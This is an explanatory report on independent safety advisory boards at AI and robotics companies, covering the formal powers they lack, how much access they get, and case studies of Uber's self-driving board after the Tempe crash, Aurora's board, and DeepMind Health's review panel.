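# Independent safety advisory boards in AI and robotics companies: what they can and cannot do without formal authority

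## What a safety advisory board is and what authority it lacks

A safety advisory board is a standing panel, made up mostly of outsiders, that advises a company on the safety or ethics of its products. The company is free to reject the advice. Uber, for example, set up a six-member board in October 2019 to review the policies of its self-driving division and suggest changes, as VentureBeat (2019) reported. Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles, appointed a Safety Advisory Board of outside experts to point out where the company could do better. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced an expert council on well-being and AI in October 2025 but kept the final say, writing, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

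The law sets no requirements for establishing an advisory board. According to *Advisory Boards* (2024), a guide from the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), charters therefore vary widely, and the advice may go to management, the board of directors or both. Companies also call these boards "councils" or "committees".

Advisory boards come from ordinary business, where their purpose is to help a company grow. A law firm's guide, Bradley's *The Role of Advisory Boards in Scaling* (2025), recommends them to private companies as a way to expand faster and use capital more efficiently. So readers can't assume that a company's "advisory council" reviews safety. Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, has a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council of former senators and senior defence and intelligence officials, but reviewing the safety of the company's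 products is not the council's task. Its main job, as Anthropic (2025) described it, is to find valuable government uses for AI, though members also help develop standards for responsible use.

### Other bodies that oversee safety

An advisory board has a similar name to a board of directors, but it lacks the directors' legal power over the company. Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* has directors manage the company's business or direct those who do. Directors owe the company and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care, according to the state's own explainer, Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*. British law makes the same distinction between directors, who are personally liable for breaches of duty, and advisers, who "only give advice", in the words of the law firm LegalVision. Because advisers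 owe shareholders no duty, they can put public safety ahead of profit without breaching one, but nobody can hold them legally accountable for what the company then does.

In Delaware, a company's board can resolve to give a committee nearly all of its powers, but the committee must consist of directors. A panel of outsiders therefore cannot become such a committee unless its members become directors. A committee's authority is hard to judge from its title. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the board, and when OpenAI (2024) created it, its job was to make recommendations to the full board. Within months, the company had also given it the authority to delay a release, as OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) explains. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found board-level risk committees at only three of the twelve AI companies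 it assessed.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes a trade-off for ethics boards made up of employees, which also applies to an internal safety department because its members are employees too. Insiders can find things out more easily and understand how the company works, but senior management can disband the group, and its members have less protection if they push for unwelcome measures.

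An outside auditor has a narrower job than an advisory board. The auditor checks whether particular controls work and reports the result, whereas advisers can question whether the product is a good idea at all. Some evaluators now work as embedded assessors, members of an outside group who work inside an AI company with agreed access. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, welcome this step but point out that working inside the company, even with a right to publish, does not give assessors the power to stop anything.

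A regulator is a public body with powers from statute. In a letter to Congress, Uber (2020) acknowledged that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can remove unsafe vehicles from the road and write rules for the equipment of autonomous ones. Other public bodies are advisory. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and makes recommendations. After a fatal crash involving one of Uber's test vehicles, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessment reports from companies testing automated vehicles on public roads, because it could not impose the requirement itself.

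Recent American policy relies on several of these bodies but omits advisory boards. On September 29, 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord with four layers of control. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* lists these as internal controls, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of directors to oversee the reports. The accord is voluntary, and a company could meet all its terms without appointing an outside adviser. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026 and to aim for a first committee review by the end of January.

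### Six separate powers

Formal authority is the power, fixed in law, charter or contract, to make, block or delay a decision. A company can grant a board one of these powers and keep the others.

The largest power an advisory board lacks is the power to approve or veto decisions. For safety boards, the most important of these are deployment decisions, meaning choices to test a product in public or to release, expand, restrict or withdraw it. Some boards can block a release, but an advisory board by definition cannot. A power to delay is weaker because it changes the date and leaves the final choice to someone else, though a long enough delay may amount to a veto in a fast-moving market.

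An advisory board may receive information without having the power to demand it. OpenAI's committee of directors can require reports from the company's leadership. Schuett and colleagues note that an external board without this right has to rely on public information and whatever the company decides to share. A board with the power to publish can release its findings without asking permission. The former ethics board of Axon, which makes police equipment, published two annual reports. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) argue that a company should have to respond publicly even to recommendations it is free to refuse. Both sit on the board that reviews content decisions at Meta.

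A board that can appoint directors influences the company indirectly, by choosing people who will make later decisions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, has this power. The sixth power is control of a budget, which lets a board commission its own tests or hire its own lawyers. Schuett and colleagues found boards with essentially no funding, and put the annual budget of Meta's Oversight Board at $20 million.

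Power over information, publication, appointments or money does not let a board stop a product, but each gives it authority over smaller decisions, such as whether a document is shared or a report is published. The table shows the usual pattern, though a particular charter, contract or statute may differ.

| Body | Approve or veto | Delay | Demand information | Publish | Appoint directors | Control a budget |
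|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory board | No | No | Sometimes, by charter | Sometimes, by charter | No | Rarely |
| Board of directors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually only to fill vacancies | Yes |
| Committee of directors | By delegation | By delegation | By delegation | By delegation | Rarely | By delegation |
| Internal safety department | By delegation | By delegation | Within its remit | With company consent | No | Within management's limits |
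| Outside auditor | No | No | By contract | By contract | No | Its own fee |
| Regulator | By statute | By statute | By statute | Usually | No | Public funds |

The two "sometimes" entries in the first row cover a wide range of arrangements. One advisory board may learn of a product on the day it is announced, while another may read the safety report beforehand, question the engineers and publish its opinion. The company is equally free to ignore both. Anthropic's trust has a right to information but no veto over releases. It is more than an advisory board because it appoints directors, but its role in individual releases is consultative. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the trust receives the deployment decision, the report on safeguards and the feedback on that report before the company goes ahead. A company can also accept a duty to consult the board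 before it decides or announces, which restricts when the company may act but not what it does.

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control strictly, as the capacity to prevent, interrupt or constrain an action while there is still time. They explicitly exclude warning, auditing, publishing and recommending. They hold that people need information, authority, independence and time to exercise control. An advisory board can have the other three but lacks authority, so it controls nothing under their definition. They also write, however, that the most informative measure of control is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before any stop was needed. An advisory board could do well on that measure through influence, which here means any effect on a decision that does not come from formal authority.

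### Five design questions

Schuett and colleagues, writing for frontier AI companies, provide the standard framework for describing these boards. Their term "ethics board" is broader than "advisory board" because it covers any collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, including employee committees and boards whose decisions are binding. They group the choices a founder must make under five questions.

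1. What are the board's responsibilities? It might advise the directors, oversee releases, support risk assessments, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles or take reports from whistleblowers.
2. What is its legal structure? An external board is a separate entity with a contract, and the contract can give its decisions legal force. An internal board is part of the company, which makes binding decisions very difficult to arrange.
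3. Who are the members? This covers how they join and leave, how many there are, what they know, how much time they give and what they earn. Most boards have between 10 and 20 members. Axon's had two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between.
4. How does the board decide, and do its decisions bind? Dull procedural rules matter here. A board that can meet only when the company calls a meeting will be of little use in an emergency.
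5. What resources does it have, in money, information and outside expertise?

The paper does not recommend one design. It argues that the right choices depend on the company, and it describes a board as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates work done elsewhere. It gives reasons, often persuasive ones, why certain choices would reduce risk, but it does not measure the effect of any of them. It is best read as a list of the ways boards with the same title can differ.

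### The argument for advisory boards

If a board cannot stop a product, the case for having one must run through influence. The case has five premises:

1. The board learns of a deployment decision while the company can still change it.
2. The members are competent to judge that decision.
3. They say what they think.
4. The company has reason to listen.
5. The effect lasts.

The conclusion is that the company makes safer deployment decisions than it would without the board. That difference is the board's counterfactual effect.

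The condition "while the company can still change it" is harder to meet than it looks. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, many of which made it inevitable. Advisers who see a finished product a week before launch may therefore be too late to influence it.

Competence is specific to the task. Someone who can judge well whether a chatbot could harm a distressed teenager may have nothing useful to say about how a lorry brakes. Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise. They also warn that reviewing a company's risk management takes knowledge that most members will not have, and more hours than a part-time board can easily give.

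The third premise concerns both candour and who receives the advice. Frank advice to a manager who cannot change the plan has no effect, which is one reason Schuett and colleagues favour a direct channel to the board of directors.

The lack of formal authority starts to matter with the fourth premise. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on a theory of regulation in which a warning has little force once the recipient knows that no order will ever follow. An advisory board can never give orders, so the company needs another reason to pay attention. It may find the advice convincing, or it may fear what members would say in public or that they would resign. Cautious directors also have a legal motive to ask for advice and follow it, because section 141 protects directors who rely in good faith on the opinion of an expert whom the company chose with reasonable care. The section does not require them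 to do either.

A company can accept an advisory board's recommendation for one release and drop it at the next. It can also rewrite the board's charter or dissolve the board.

The argument fails if any one of its five premises is false. Even excellent advisers change nothing if they are told too late or keep quiet. Suppose that each premise holds in four cases out of five, given that the earlier ones hold. All five then hold together in 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 of cases, or about one in three. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones. The failures probably also cluster, because a company that means to listen has a motive to choose good advisers and tell them things early, while one that wants only the appearance of oversight is likely to fail in several ways at once.

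A safety advisory board that can manage only a quick check may leave the company with less scrutiny than it had before. Schuett and colleagues point out that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they believe the board is doing it for them.

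## Uber's self-driving safety board

Uber created its self-driving advisory board after one of its test vehicles killed a pedestrian in 2018. Uber made its best-documented safety reforms before it announced the board's members, so the timing matters when judging the board.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), the division developing self-driving vehicles. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact.

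The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. It disregarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it never correctly predicted her path. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

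The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. ATG had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, since the alarm might be false, and to rely on the operator. It also would not brake hard just to soften an unavoidable crash.

The Volvo's factory-installed automatic braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. In simulations with only the factory braking active, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed to less than 10 mph before hitting her in the other three.

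The NTSB found that the operator's inattention was the probable cause. She would have had two to four seconds to react if she had been watching the road. The NTSB also listed three contributing failures at ATG: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency (people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails). It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

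ATG had more than 1,000 employees at the time but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing. The head of operations assessed those risks as an extra duty, without experience in safety management. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, ATG did have a technical System Safety team, but no separate group responsible for the safety of day-to-day operations.

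Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each test car. One watched the road while the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. In September and October ATG gave both jobs to a single operator, which allowed it to run more cars. A new tablet made the recording easier, but the operator now had to look away from the road to use it. She also had no colleague to spot a hazard or remind her to put her phone away.

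ATG's cameras filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even these occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. ATG dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary rules called for dismissing anyone who used a phone while operating a vehicle.

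### Two reviews and a restart

Uber took its self-driving cars off public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. By May, Uber had started a safety review and hired Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, to advise on safety culture, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Hires Ex-Regulator for Safety Advice; Website Says Software Flaw Caused Accident* (2018). ATG's staff conducted one review, and the law firm LeClairRyan led another with Hart.

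The internal audit had three working groups, for operations, technology and organisation. Among other things, they recommended an independent system that would brake automatically when a collision was imminent. They also wanted every vehicle to pass a set of track tests before going on the road, and asked ATG to find better ways of keeping operators alert.

LeClairRyan concentrated on how ATG managed safety. It mainly recommended a safety management system, an organisation-wide set of procedures for finding, controlling and checking risks. It also told ATG to appoint a senior manager for operational safety, check on operators without warning, retrain them regularly and write an up-to-date description of every job. The firm modelled its advice on aviation, nuclear power and shipping, according to Global Legal Post's *Lawyers report on Uber self-driving safety issues*. It acknowledged that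 these industries were imperfect models because ATG had to test on real roads while relying on people to monitor a machine that seldom failed, a situation with "very little precedent".

The advisory board resulted from a recommendation that an independent external review board examine ATG's policies, processes and procedures. Gardner Business Media's *Uber Forms Robo-Taxi Board* notes that this was one of several recommendations in the report. Most of the others concerned ATG's own staff and procedures.

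The review concentrated on safety culture and the supervision of road tests, according to *Uber ATG Safety Report* (2018), a post on a blog about the safety of autonomous systems. The review did not go far into the software. The post also describes the system safety section of Uber's own safety report as "for the most part aspirational", because the section dealt mainly with plans.

LeClairRyan had no more power over ATG than an advisory board would have. Still, the NTSB concluded that ATG made numerous organisational and operational changes largely because of the firm's recommendations. This is the best evidence in the Uber case that outside advice can change how a company tests its products. But the circumstances were exceptional. The cars were off the road, federal investigators were telling ATG about problems they had found, and Uber was applying to Pennsylvania for permission to resume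 testing. The case therefore doesn't show how ATG would have treated the same advice in 2017.

Uber's cars returned to Pittsburgh in the summer of 2018 with people driving them. ATG resumed autonomous testing on public roads on December 20, 2018, after making these changes:

- **Route and speed.** ATG limited testing to a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph. The limit at the time of the crash had been 45 mph. It carried no passengers.
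- **Operators.** Every car carried two people again, now called "mission specialists". They had at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation, and could spend no more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat.
- **Monitoring.** A camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.
- **Braking.** Volvo's automatic braking stayed on. Uber's software no longer delayed emergency braking, and it would brake to soften a crash as well as to prevent one.
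- **Prediction.** The software remembered where an object had been even after reclassifying it, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing in the middle of a block.
- **Organisation.** A new safety department, under an experienced safety manager, took over operational safety and training. Any employee could report a concern and request a halt to testing.

ATG simulated the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software and found that the car would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact and missed Herzberg. The result is encouraging, but ATG ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers already knew in detail. In May 2019 ATG told investigators that its safety management system would still take four or five years to implement fully.

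The advisory board had no part in any of this. Uber may have promised one in 2018, since *Notes on Uber's "Please take us back" safety plan*, a blogger's comments on the plan, mentions "a new advisory board". But Uber did not announce the members until October 2019, ten months after it resumed testing.

### The board's members and work

Uber called its panel the Self-Driving Safety and Responsibility Advisory Board, or SARA. According to VentureBeat, its job was to review ATG's policies, point out risks and recommend responses. It could also comment on ATG's overall priorities and on how the division developed its technology and brought it to market. The board had some responsibility for public relations too, since members would look for ways to improve public understanding of self-driving cars and help shape what ATG said in industry discussions.

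The board was to meet four times a year and had already met once when Uber announced it. Members had two-year terms, with positions rotating annually. The table lists the members and what happened to them after Uber sold ATG to Aurora.

| Member | Background | Uber, 2019 | Aurora, 2021 | Aurora, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Snyder | Airline safety executive | Chair | Member | Member |
| Jeffrey Runge | Former head of NHTSA | Vice-chair | Member | Member |
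| David Carbaugh | Former Boeing test pilot and chief pilot for flight operations safety | Secretary | Member | Member |
| Shailen Bhatt | President of the Intelligent Transportation Society of America | Member | Member | No longer listed |
| Adrian Lund | Former president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | Member | Member | Chair |
| Victoria Nneji | Robotics lecturer at Duke University | Member | Member | No longer listed |
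| Karen Rasmussen | Director of the Independent Carrier Safety Association | Not a member | Member | Vice-chair |

The members' backgrounds suited the problems that LeClairRyan had found. Snyder and Carbaugh came from aviation, the industry where safety management systems are most familiar, and Runge had run the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety. The board had less obvious expertise in the software that identifies objects and predicts their movements, and Nneji was its only robotics academic.

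The board also had the obvious task of pressing ATG to finish its safety management system. This was the NTSB's only recommendation to ATG in its final report, adopted on November 19, 2019, about a month after Uber's announcement. ATG did not expect to finish the system until 2024. A board of safety executives could have asked for progress at every meeting and objected if ATG wanted to expand testing before the system was ready. It is not known whether the members did either.

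No finding or recommendation by the board appears to be public. Uber listed the board among its reforms in a letter to Congress in February 2020 and cited it again that August in an updated safety report. Transport Topics' *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* described the report as Uber's first major attempt to answer criticism since the NTSB's verdict. Neither the letter nor the article mentions any advice from the board. Confidential advice can be useful, and members may speak more freely in private, but outsiders can't tell whether ATG followed this board's advice, rejected it or never received any of substance.

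Uber has another panel with a similar name, the Safety Advisory Board, which dates from 2015 and advises on the ride-hailing business. According to the NTSB, Uber's own safety staff were similarly divided at the time of the crash, with one team focused on rides and a separate technical team at ATG. It is unclear whether the ride-hailing board has ever covered self-driving cars, but circumstantial evidence suggests it has not. LeClairRyan recommended a new board for ATG three years after the ride-hailing board began, and Uber named only the new one when it described its self-driving reforms to Congress.

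When Uber announced in December 2020 that it would sell ATG to Aurora, the members of the self-driving board were just over halfway through their first terms. If they kept to their schedule, they had met about five times.

### From Uber to Aurora

In June 2021, all six members joined Aurora's first Safety Advisory Board, along with Rasmussen, who came from the trucking industry. *Our updated Safety Report and first-ever Safety Advisory Board* (Beuse, 2021) announced the appointments. Nat Beuse, Aurora's chief safety officer, had been head of safety at ATG the previous summer, so the members already knew the executive they would be advising and part of the organisation that Aurora had bought. Aurora wanted their views on its general approach to safety, its management of risk and its dealings with regulators and the public.

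The board faced its most important test when Aurora decided to run trucks without a driver. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), published shortly before the launch, describes a more active board than Uber's. Aurora's board met every month, and its members had ridden in the company's vehicles several times. By then it had five members, and Bhatt and Nneji were not among them.

The same report describes how Aurora decides to launch, and the advisory board has no role in the process. A separate body of senior Aurora executives, the Safety Review Board, makes the decision. Aurora's managers first review the test results, the main safety measurements, the remaining risks and the readiness of operating procedures. They also check the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use. The executives then decide together, and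 can demand more work before approving a launch or accept a remaining risk.

Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston at the end of April 2025, after closing its safety case, the company's term for completing the safety argument and its evidence. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Aurora Begins Commercial Driverless Trucking in Texas*, its trucks had by then covered more than 1,200 miles without a driver. Before the launch, FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut* said that the advisory board "provides additional oversight". That description is generous, since the board had no role in the launch process. Members may have raised doubts at their monthly meetings, and executives may have acted on them, but Aurora does not appear to have disclosed either.

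Aurora has been more open about its auditors' conclusions than about those of its advisory board. According to the 2025 report, TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, spent two months examining Aurora's safety management system, interviewed the chief executive and a random selection of employees, and found the system effective. Edge Case, an engineering firm, later spent three months on the safety case and judged it well structured and in line with good industry practice, as Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* reported. Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board of directors, though Aurora said he had no part in choosing the project or influencing the findings. About the advisory board, Aurora has disclosed the members' names, how often they met and that they had been for rides.

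PACCAR, an outside company that makes trucks Aurora uses, visibly changed how Aurora operated. At the launch, an observer sat in the back of the cab. Within weeks, PACCAR pushed for the observer to sit behind the wheel while the vehicles still contained prototype parts, according to ABC15's *Aurora ready to roll out driverless trucks in Phoenix* (2026). Aurora moved the observer. PACCAR had influence because Aurora needed its trucks and cooperation, while the advisory board had no comparable leverage.

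In July 2026 Aurora went further and put a second generation of trucks on the road with no observer, as FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* reported. These trucks came from another manufacturer, International, and Aurora closed a new safety case for them. PACCAR and Volvo had still not fully approved operation without an observer. Independent safety experts could be expected to have an opinion on whether to remove the last person from the cab, but Aurora does not appear to have published one from its advisers.

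The next dispute was over how driverless trucks should warn traffic when they break down. US rules require a driver to set out warning triangles around a truck stopped on the shoulder of a highway, which a truck with no one aboard cannot do. Federal regulators granted an exemption that lets driverless trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Truck safety groups and an association of independent drivers had objected, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. Aurora expects to have 200 driverless trucks operating by the end of 2026 and hopes for tens of thousands by the end of the decade. Rasmussen has spent her career around trucking companies, and Lund used to run an institute devoted to reducing road deaths. Their opinions on the beacons would be useful, but they do not seem to be public either.

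### Could such a board have prevented the crash?

If ATG had appointed the same six people in early 2017, a year before the crash, to meet quarterly with the same remit, they would probably have noticed the organisational failings and missed most of the technical ones. This is an inference from the NTSB's findings, and it is easier to make in hindsight because we know which questions they should have asked.

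An airline safety executive joining such a panel would naturally have asked who was in charge of safety and what the safety plan was. ATG would have had to answer that the head of operations was in charge and that it had no safety division or safety plan. People from aviation would likely have asked about fatigue too, and ATG had no fatigue policy, only a memo sent to supervisors in February 2018.

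The board would probably have learned about the removal of the second operator, though perhaps not in time to argue against it. ATG called the two operators the "pilot" and "co-pilot", and Carbaugh, a former Boeing test pilot, would very likely have asked questions about losing the co-pilot. But ATG had no duty to consult anyone. It made the change about five months before the crash, which would have left time for one or two quarterly meetings, possibly only after the decision.

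It is less clear whether the board would have discovered that ATG neglected its camera footage. An adviser who asked whether ATG monitored its operators would have heard, truthfully, that every car had a camera. Only a more specific question, such as how many hours of video supervisors had watched in the past month, would have revealed the problem, because ATG kept no record of how often it checked. The 18 violations of the phone policy would have been a strong warning if ATG had shown them to the board. Drug testing would have been even harder to judge through meetings alone. ATG had a respectable written policy but applied it inconsistently across sites, and the board would have needed an audit to discover this.

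Lund and Runge both knew a great deal about car safety, and either might have asked whether Volvo's automatic braking was still working. But ATG had a plausible technical reason for switching it off, and a part-time panel might well have accepted it. The one-second delay in emergency braking and the disregarded positions were software details that probably would never have reached a quarterly presentation. A careful outsider could have found one gap by comparing the operators' training with the software's design. ATG used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators to expect jaywalkers, and operators said they routinely met them on the road, but the software made no allowance for jaywalking.

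The board's best chance of preventing Herzberg's death would have been to persuade ATG, months beforehand, to restore the second operator or check the videos regularly, because no adviser could have known that this operator would watch her phone that night.

ATG was willing to seek outside expertise before the crash. In 2017 it asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute, for help with a framework for autonomous-vehicle safety, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics*. But that was a general research project, and nobody was asking ATG to slow down. Restoring the second operator would have meant fewer test cars or a larger payroll. At the time, Uber was scrambling to catch up with Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed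 a pedestrian*. Regular video checks would have cost much less, and ATG already had the cameras, so a board that could only advise would have had a better chance of persuading ATG to adopt them.

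## Access: what the board is told, and when

In 2017, an advisory board at ATG would have known only what ATG's managers showed it. The argument for advisory boards therefore depends on access, because its first two premises are that members learn of a decision in time and can judge it. Access has four parts: documents and data, freedom to question staff, early notice of plans, and control of the agenda. A company can grant three of these and still keep the board away from its most important decisions.

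### How a company can limit access

Members need the test results, incident reports and contracts behind a decision as well as the presentation about it. A company can give them a summary that omits the awkward results. It can also send them a thousand pages the night before a meeting, which leaves them too little time to find those results.

Engineers often know about problems that nobody has written down, so board members also need to talk to staff. A company can limit these conversations without forbidding them, by sending only senior managers to meetings, having a manager sit in on interviews, or keeping a list of employees who may speak to outsiders. Employees who are unsure whether they may speak frankly will often keep quiet.

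A company can deprive its board of early notice by announcing a plan before asking for advice. Axon, for example, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones without consulting its ethics board about that use. A company can also do this unintentionally, by releasing products between meetings.

Board members who control the agenda can follow up a suspicion. If the company sets it instead, managers can fill the meeting with subjects on which they are doing well, and the members may give excellent advice on all of them without ever discussing the riskiest product.

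None of these tactics involves refusing advice. A company could truthfully say it had accepted every recommendation its board made, even if the board had never been told about the company's most dangerous plan.

### How much a part-time board can review

Suppose a six-member board meets for a day four times a year, as a board on Uber's quarterly schedule might, and each member spends another day preparing for each meeting. The board then has 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 person-days a year. If the company releases a software update every week, the board has 48 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.92 person-days for each release, or about an hour and a quarter per member. In that time the members would have to read about the change, question someone about it and agree on their advice, with no time left for anything else.

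Quarterly meetings also cause delays. Thirteen updates go out each quarter, and at most one or two coincide with a meeting. A plan that comes up at a random moment waits an average of six and a half weeks for the next meeting. Extra meetings can shorten the wait if the rules allow them. Meta's Oversight Board must normally give its members eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting but only two days' notice of a remote one, according to Schuett and colleagues.

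The board could concentrate on the riskiest releases. If only four of the 52 were dangerous enough to need outside review, the board would have 12 person-days for each, enough to read a safety report closely and interview the engineers. But if the company chooses the four, it again controls the board's agenda.

A part-time board is better suited to reviewing policies and processes. A rule about which tests a product must pass may stay in force for years, so advice that takes three months to arrive is still useful. Twelve person-days spent improving that rule could affect all 52 releases. But members may learn what the procedure is without learning whether anyone follows it, as could have happened with ATG's drug testing.

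More hours would help, since six members working two days a week for 46 weeks would have 552 person-days, or more than ten for each weekly release. But Schuett and colleagues found no external board that seemed to require full-time work, and they expect it to be hard to recruit qualified people for long hours because the expertise is scarce. They also suggest that individual members attend team meetings, which would let a board hear about plans earlier without assembling everyone.

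Hiring staff may be more practical. One full-time analyst working 230 days a year would add nearly five times as many days as all six members provide together. The analyst could read about every release and bring the members the few that need their judgement, so the company would no longer choose which ones they see. With a budget for commissioned audits, a board can also buy skills that its members lack. The members then have to choose the question, pick an auditor and understand the answer, which is realistic for people with a few days a year.

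### The DeepMind Health panel

DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014, tried an unusually open version of this arrangement. When it launched its health division in February 2016, it announced an Independent Review Panel of nine unpaid members. The division's main product was Streams, a mobile app that alerted hospital staff when blood tests suggested acute kidney injury, sudden damage with few early symptoms. Streams used a standard formula from England's National Health Service (NHS), not AI.

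The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) described its access as "almost unfettered". Its members signed no non-disclosure agreements and could speak to the press at any time. They chose their own subjects, and their only fixed duty was to publish an annual report. The company gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and experts, and they could make appointments without its approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and the company covered the difference. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who had picked the members, admitted that the company's lawyers "took a little more convincing" about the lack of non-disclosure agreements. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, the head of the Royal Statistical Society urged other companies handling sensitive data to follow DeepMind's example.

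The panel arrived too late to advise on the division's most controversial decision. In October and November 2015, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had sent DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients so that it could test Streams. The members could only investigate the transfer afterwards.

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel commissioned a legal opinion from the law firm Mills & Reeve, which saw the unredacted contracts. The firm concluded that DeepMind had only processed data on behalf of the Royal Free hospital and had not broken its agreements, which left the hospital responsible for any breach of data protection law. It also criticised DeepMind for doing too little to calm fears that patient records would end up with Google. In July 2017, the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. The panel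 (2018) noted that the ruling was consistent with its legal advice about DeepMind's role. But the panel had no authority to review the hospital's actions and had not discussed the data transfer with it, so it could examine only DeepMind's side of the arrangement.

The panel's security audit shows how a small budget can make up for missing expertise. The members acknowledged that they could not assess the software themselves, so they invited three specialist firms to bid and hired First Base Technologies. Its analysts spent two weeks on the app, the servers and the data centre. They found 11 vulnerabilities, ten of low severity and one of medium, and the panel published the results. In *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, the panel's chair, Julian Huppert, recalls asking Microsoft Health whether it would consider a similar audit. It replied that it didn't need one because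 it knew its software was secure.

Another firm, Hu-Tech, studied how easily hospital staff could use Streams and found that they could not operate the screen while wearing surgical gloves. It also recommended adding a warning when a phone lost its signal and doing more work on the "Will you see this person" button. By the following year, the company behind Streams had developed the warning and replaced the button, which experts thought ambiguous, with three clearer options.

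The company responded to the first report point by point. In *Independent Reviewers* (2017), DeepMind Health promised to publish all its future NHS contracts, address the security findings and hold events to consult patients. It had already published its contracts with three hospital trusts and later added one with a fourth, in Yeovil. The panel judged that public engagement had improved more than any other part of the company's work. The company was less receptive when the panel asked it to consider how hospitals might use data from Streams to monitor staff or defend against lawsuits. It replied that hospital systems already recorded the times of staff actions, and later that it had not designed Streams to manage performance.

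Even the successes are a little harder to check than they look. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel reported in 2018 that the company had dealt with the security findings, but the company's response, printed in the same report, described several fixes as planned rather than finished. The report is still much better evidence than Uber or Aurora has provided about its board, because outsiders can compare the panel's advice with what the company did next. The changes mainly affected contracts, consultation and the design of the app, and the annual reports do not describe any release that the panel stopped or delayed.

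The panel's second report included advice that suited part-time members. Experts the panel had commissioned recommended a thorough hazard analysis for every change to Streams. The panel could never have checked each change itself, but it could press the company to have a reliable method for doing so. One of the experts also examined preparations to introduce Streams at a hospital trust in Somerset before the app went live there, when advice could still influence the rollout.

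Good access did not guarantee that members could judge what they saw. Quartz reported that, at a press briefing on the first report, members did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind applied AI to health data. Some members also had no employer willing to donate their time, and the panel warned that relying on unpaid work was "not sustainable". The company agreed to pay each member £6,157 a year, the standard rate for a non-executive director in the NHS.

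The new terms placed some limits on the panel. The company asked for at least five working days' notice before members published anything outside the annual report, and the panel agreed. This gave the company time to prepare a response, but not a veto. A DeepMind executive would also make the final decision on new members.

In its 2018 report, the panel asked what would happen to the company's ethical promises if its managers left or if Alphabet, Google's parent company, overruled them, and recommended finding ways to make those promises last. King (2018) replied that June, in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, that the company was still developing its business model and would share its ideas later. He also pointed out that binding contracts gave hospitals control of their data. But the panel had asked about promises that went beyond the law, and King did not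 explain how the company would keep those promises if Alphabet decided otherwise.

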